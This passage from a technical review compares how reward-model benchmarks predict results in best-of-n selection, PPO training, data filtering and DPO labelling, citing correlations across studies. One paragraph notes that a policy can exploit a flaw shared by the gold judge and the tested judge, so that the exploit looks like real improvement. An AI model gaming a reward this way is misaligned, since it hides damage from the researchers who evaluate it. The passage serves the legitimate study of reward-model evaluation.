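| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The benchmark's rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 and 0.37 with PPO. Ma and colleagues emphasize that these correlations are higher than those of two earlier personalized benchmarks, but with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be clearly different from zero. Most of the mismatch comes from one model, InternLM2 1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy but came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9.

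The rankings of the six reward models under the two uses had a correlation of 0.94, since only two neighbouring models changed places. But a poor choice of reward model did more harm in PPO. Selection improved on the starting policy with all six models, while PPO made the policy worse with two of them. With InternLM2 20B, the PPO policy scored 0.21 on lifestyle questions and less than 0.01 on the other two subjects, which suggests that training broke down. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, so some of these failures might have been avoidable.

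Two of the six reward models more than doubled the policy's score, although none of the six came from the policy's lineage. This is further evidence that a reward model doesn't need to share the policy's lineage. The lack of a shared lineage may also help explain why the reward models' results in selection predicted their results in training here but not for Malik and colleagues, whose best selectors were the ones from a different lineage than the policy.

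### How the choice of judges and tests affects the results

A correlation between two uses depends heavily on which judges the researchers include. Across all 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72. Among the nine Tulu-family models trained on correctly labelled Tulu pairs, it is −0.26, which is compatible with no relationship. The benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting terrible reward models, but a developer choosing among good ones would learn little from it about PPO. Selection doesn't predict PPO any better among those nine models, with a correlation of −0.11.

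PPO results also depend on more settings than best-of-n results do. Malik and colleagues reported each reward model's best checkpoint across several settings, which hides any later decline. Wen and colleagues used the same settings for every model, which is fairer in one sense but can penalize a reward model whose scores would work better with a different learning rate or KL penalty. Each of these studies trained policies from only one model family, so a reversal in one of them could be specific to that family.

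Another problem is that Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Aouad and colleagues all measure quality with a gold judge that is itself a reward model. If the gold judge and the judge under test share a flaw, exploiting that flaw looks like real improvement. This probably hides more damage in reinforcement learning than in selection. Malik and colleagues largely avoid the problem by using tasks whose answers a program can check, so their results on the Llama-based models are some of the strongest evidence that the two uses can lead to different outcomes.

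### Uses that lack a matched comparison

No published experiment seems to have used the same set of judges both to filter training data and for another purpose. Liu and colleagues compare types of reward model, including process reward models, for selection and for reinforcement learning, but not for filtering. Yet one would expect filtering with a global cutoff to disagree most with best-of-n, because score differences between prompts affect which examples pass the cutoff but have no effect on best-of-n.

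Rejection sampling is closer to selection. Keeping the best of 16 answers to each prompt gives the same answers that best-of-16 would return, so selection results measure the quality of such a dataset, but not how much a policy would learn from it.

Labelling for DPO also lacks a good comparison with PPO. The study behind Preference Proxy Evaluations trained nine policies with DPO but none with PPO. Malik and colleagues offer one indirect comparison. A Tulu policy trained with DPO on the Tulu preference pairs, labelled by GPT-4o, scored 60.3 on the same nine tasks, and policies trained with PPO, using reward models trained on those pairs, scored 59.5 to 60.7. GPT-4o's labels were about equally useful either way, but a comparison with only one labelling judge can't show whether the best judge for DPO is also the best for PPO. The 17 reward models, which already have results for two uses, would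 be a good starting point for a fuller test. Researchers would need to use each one to label DPO pairs and to filter training data, with the same Tulu policy and prompts.
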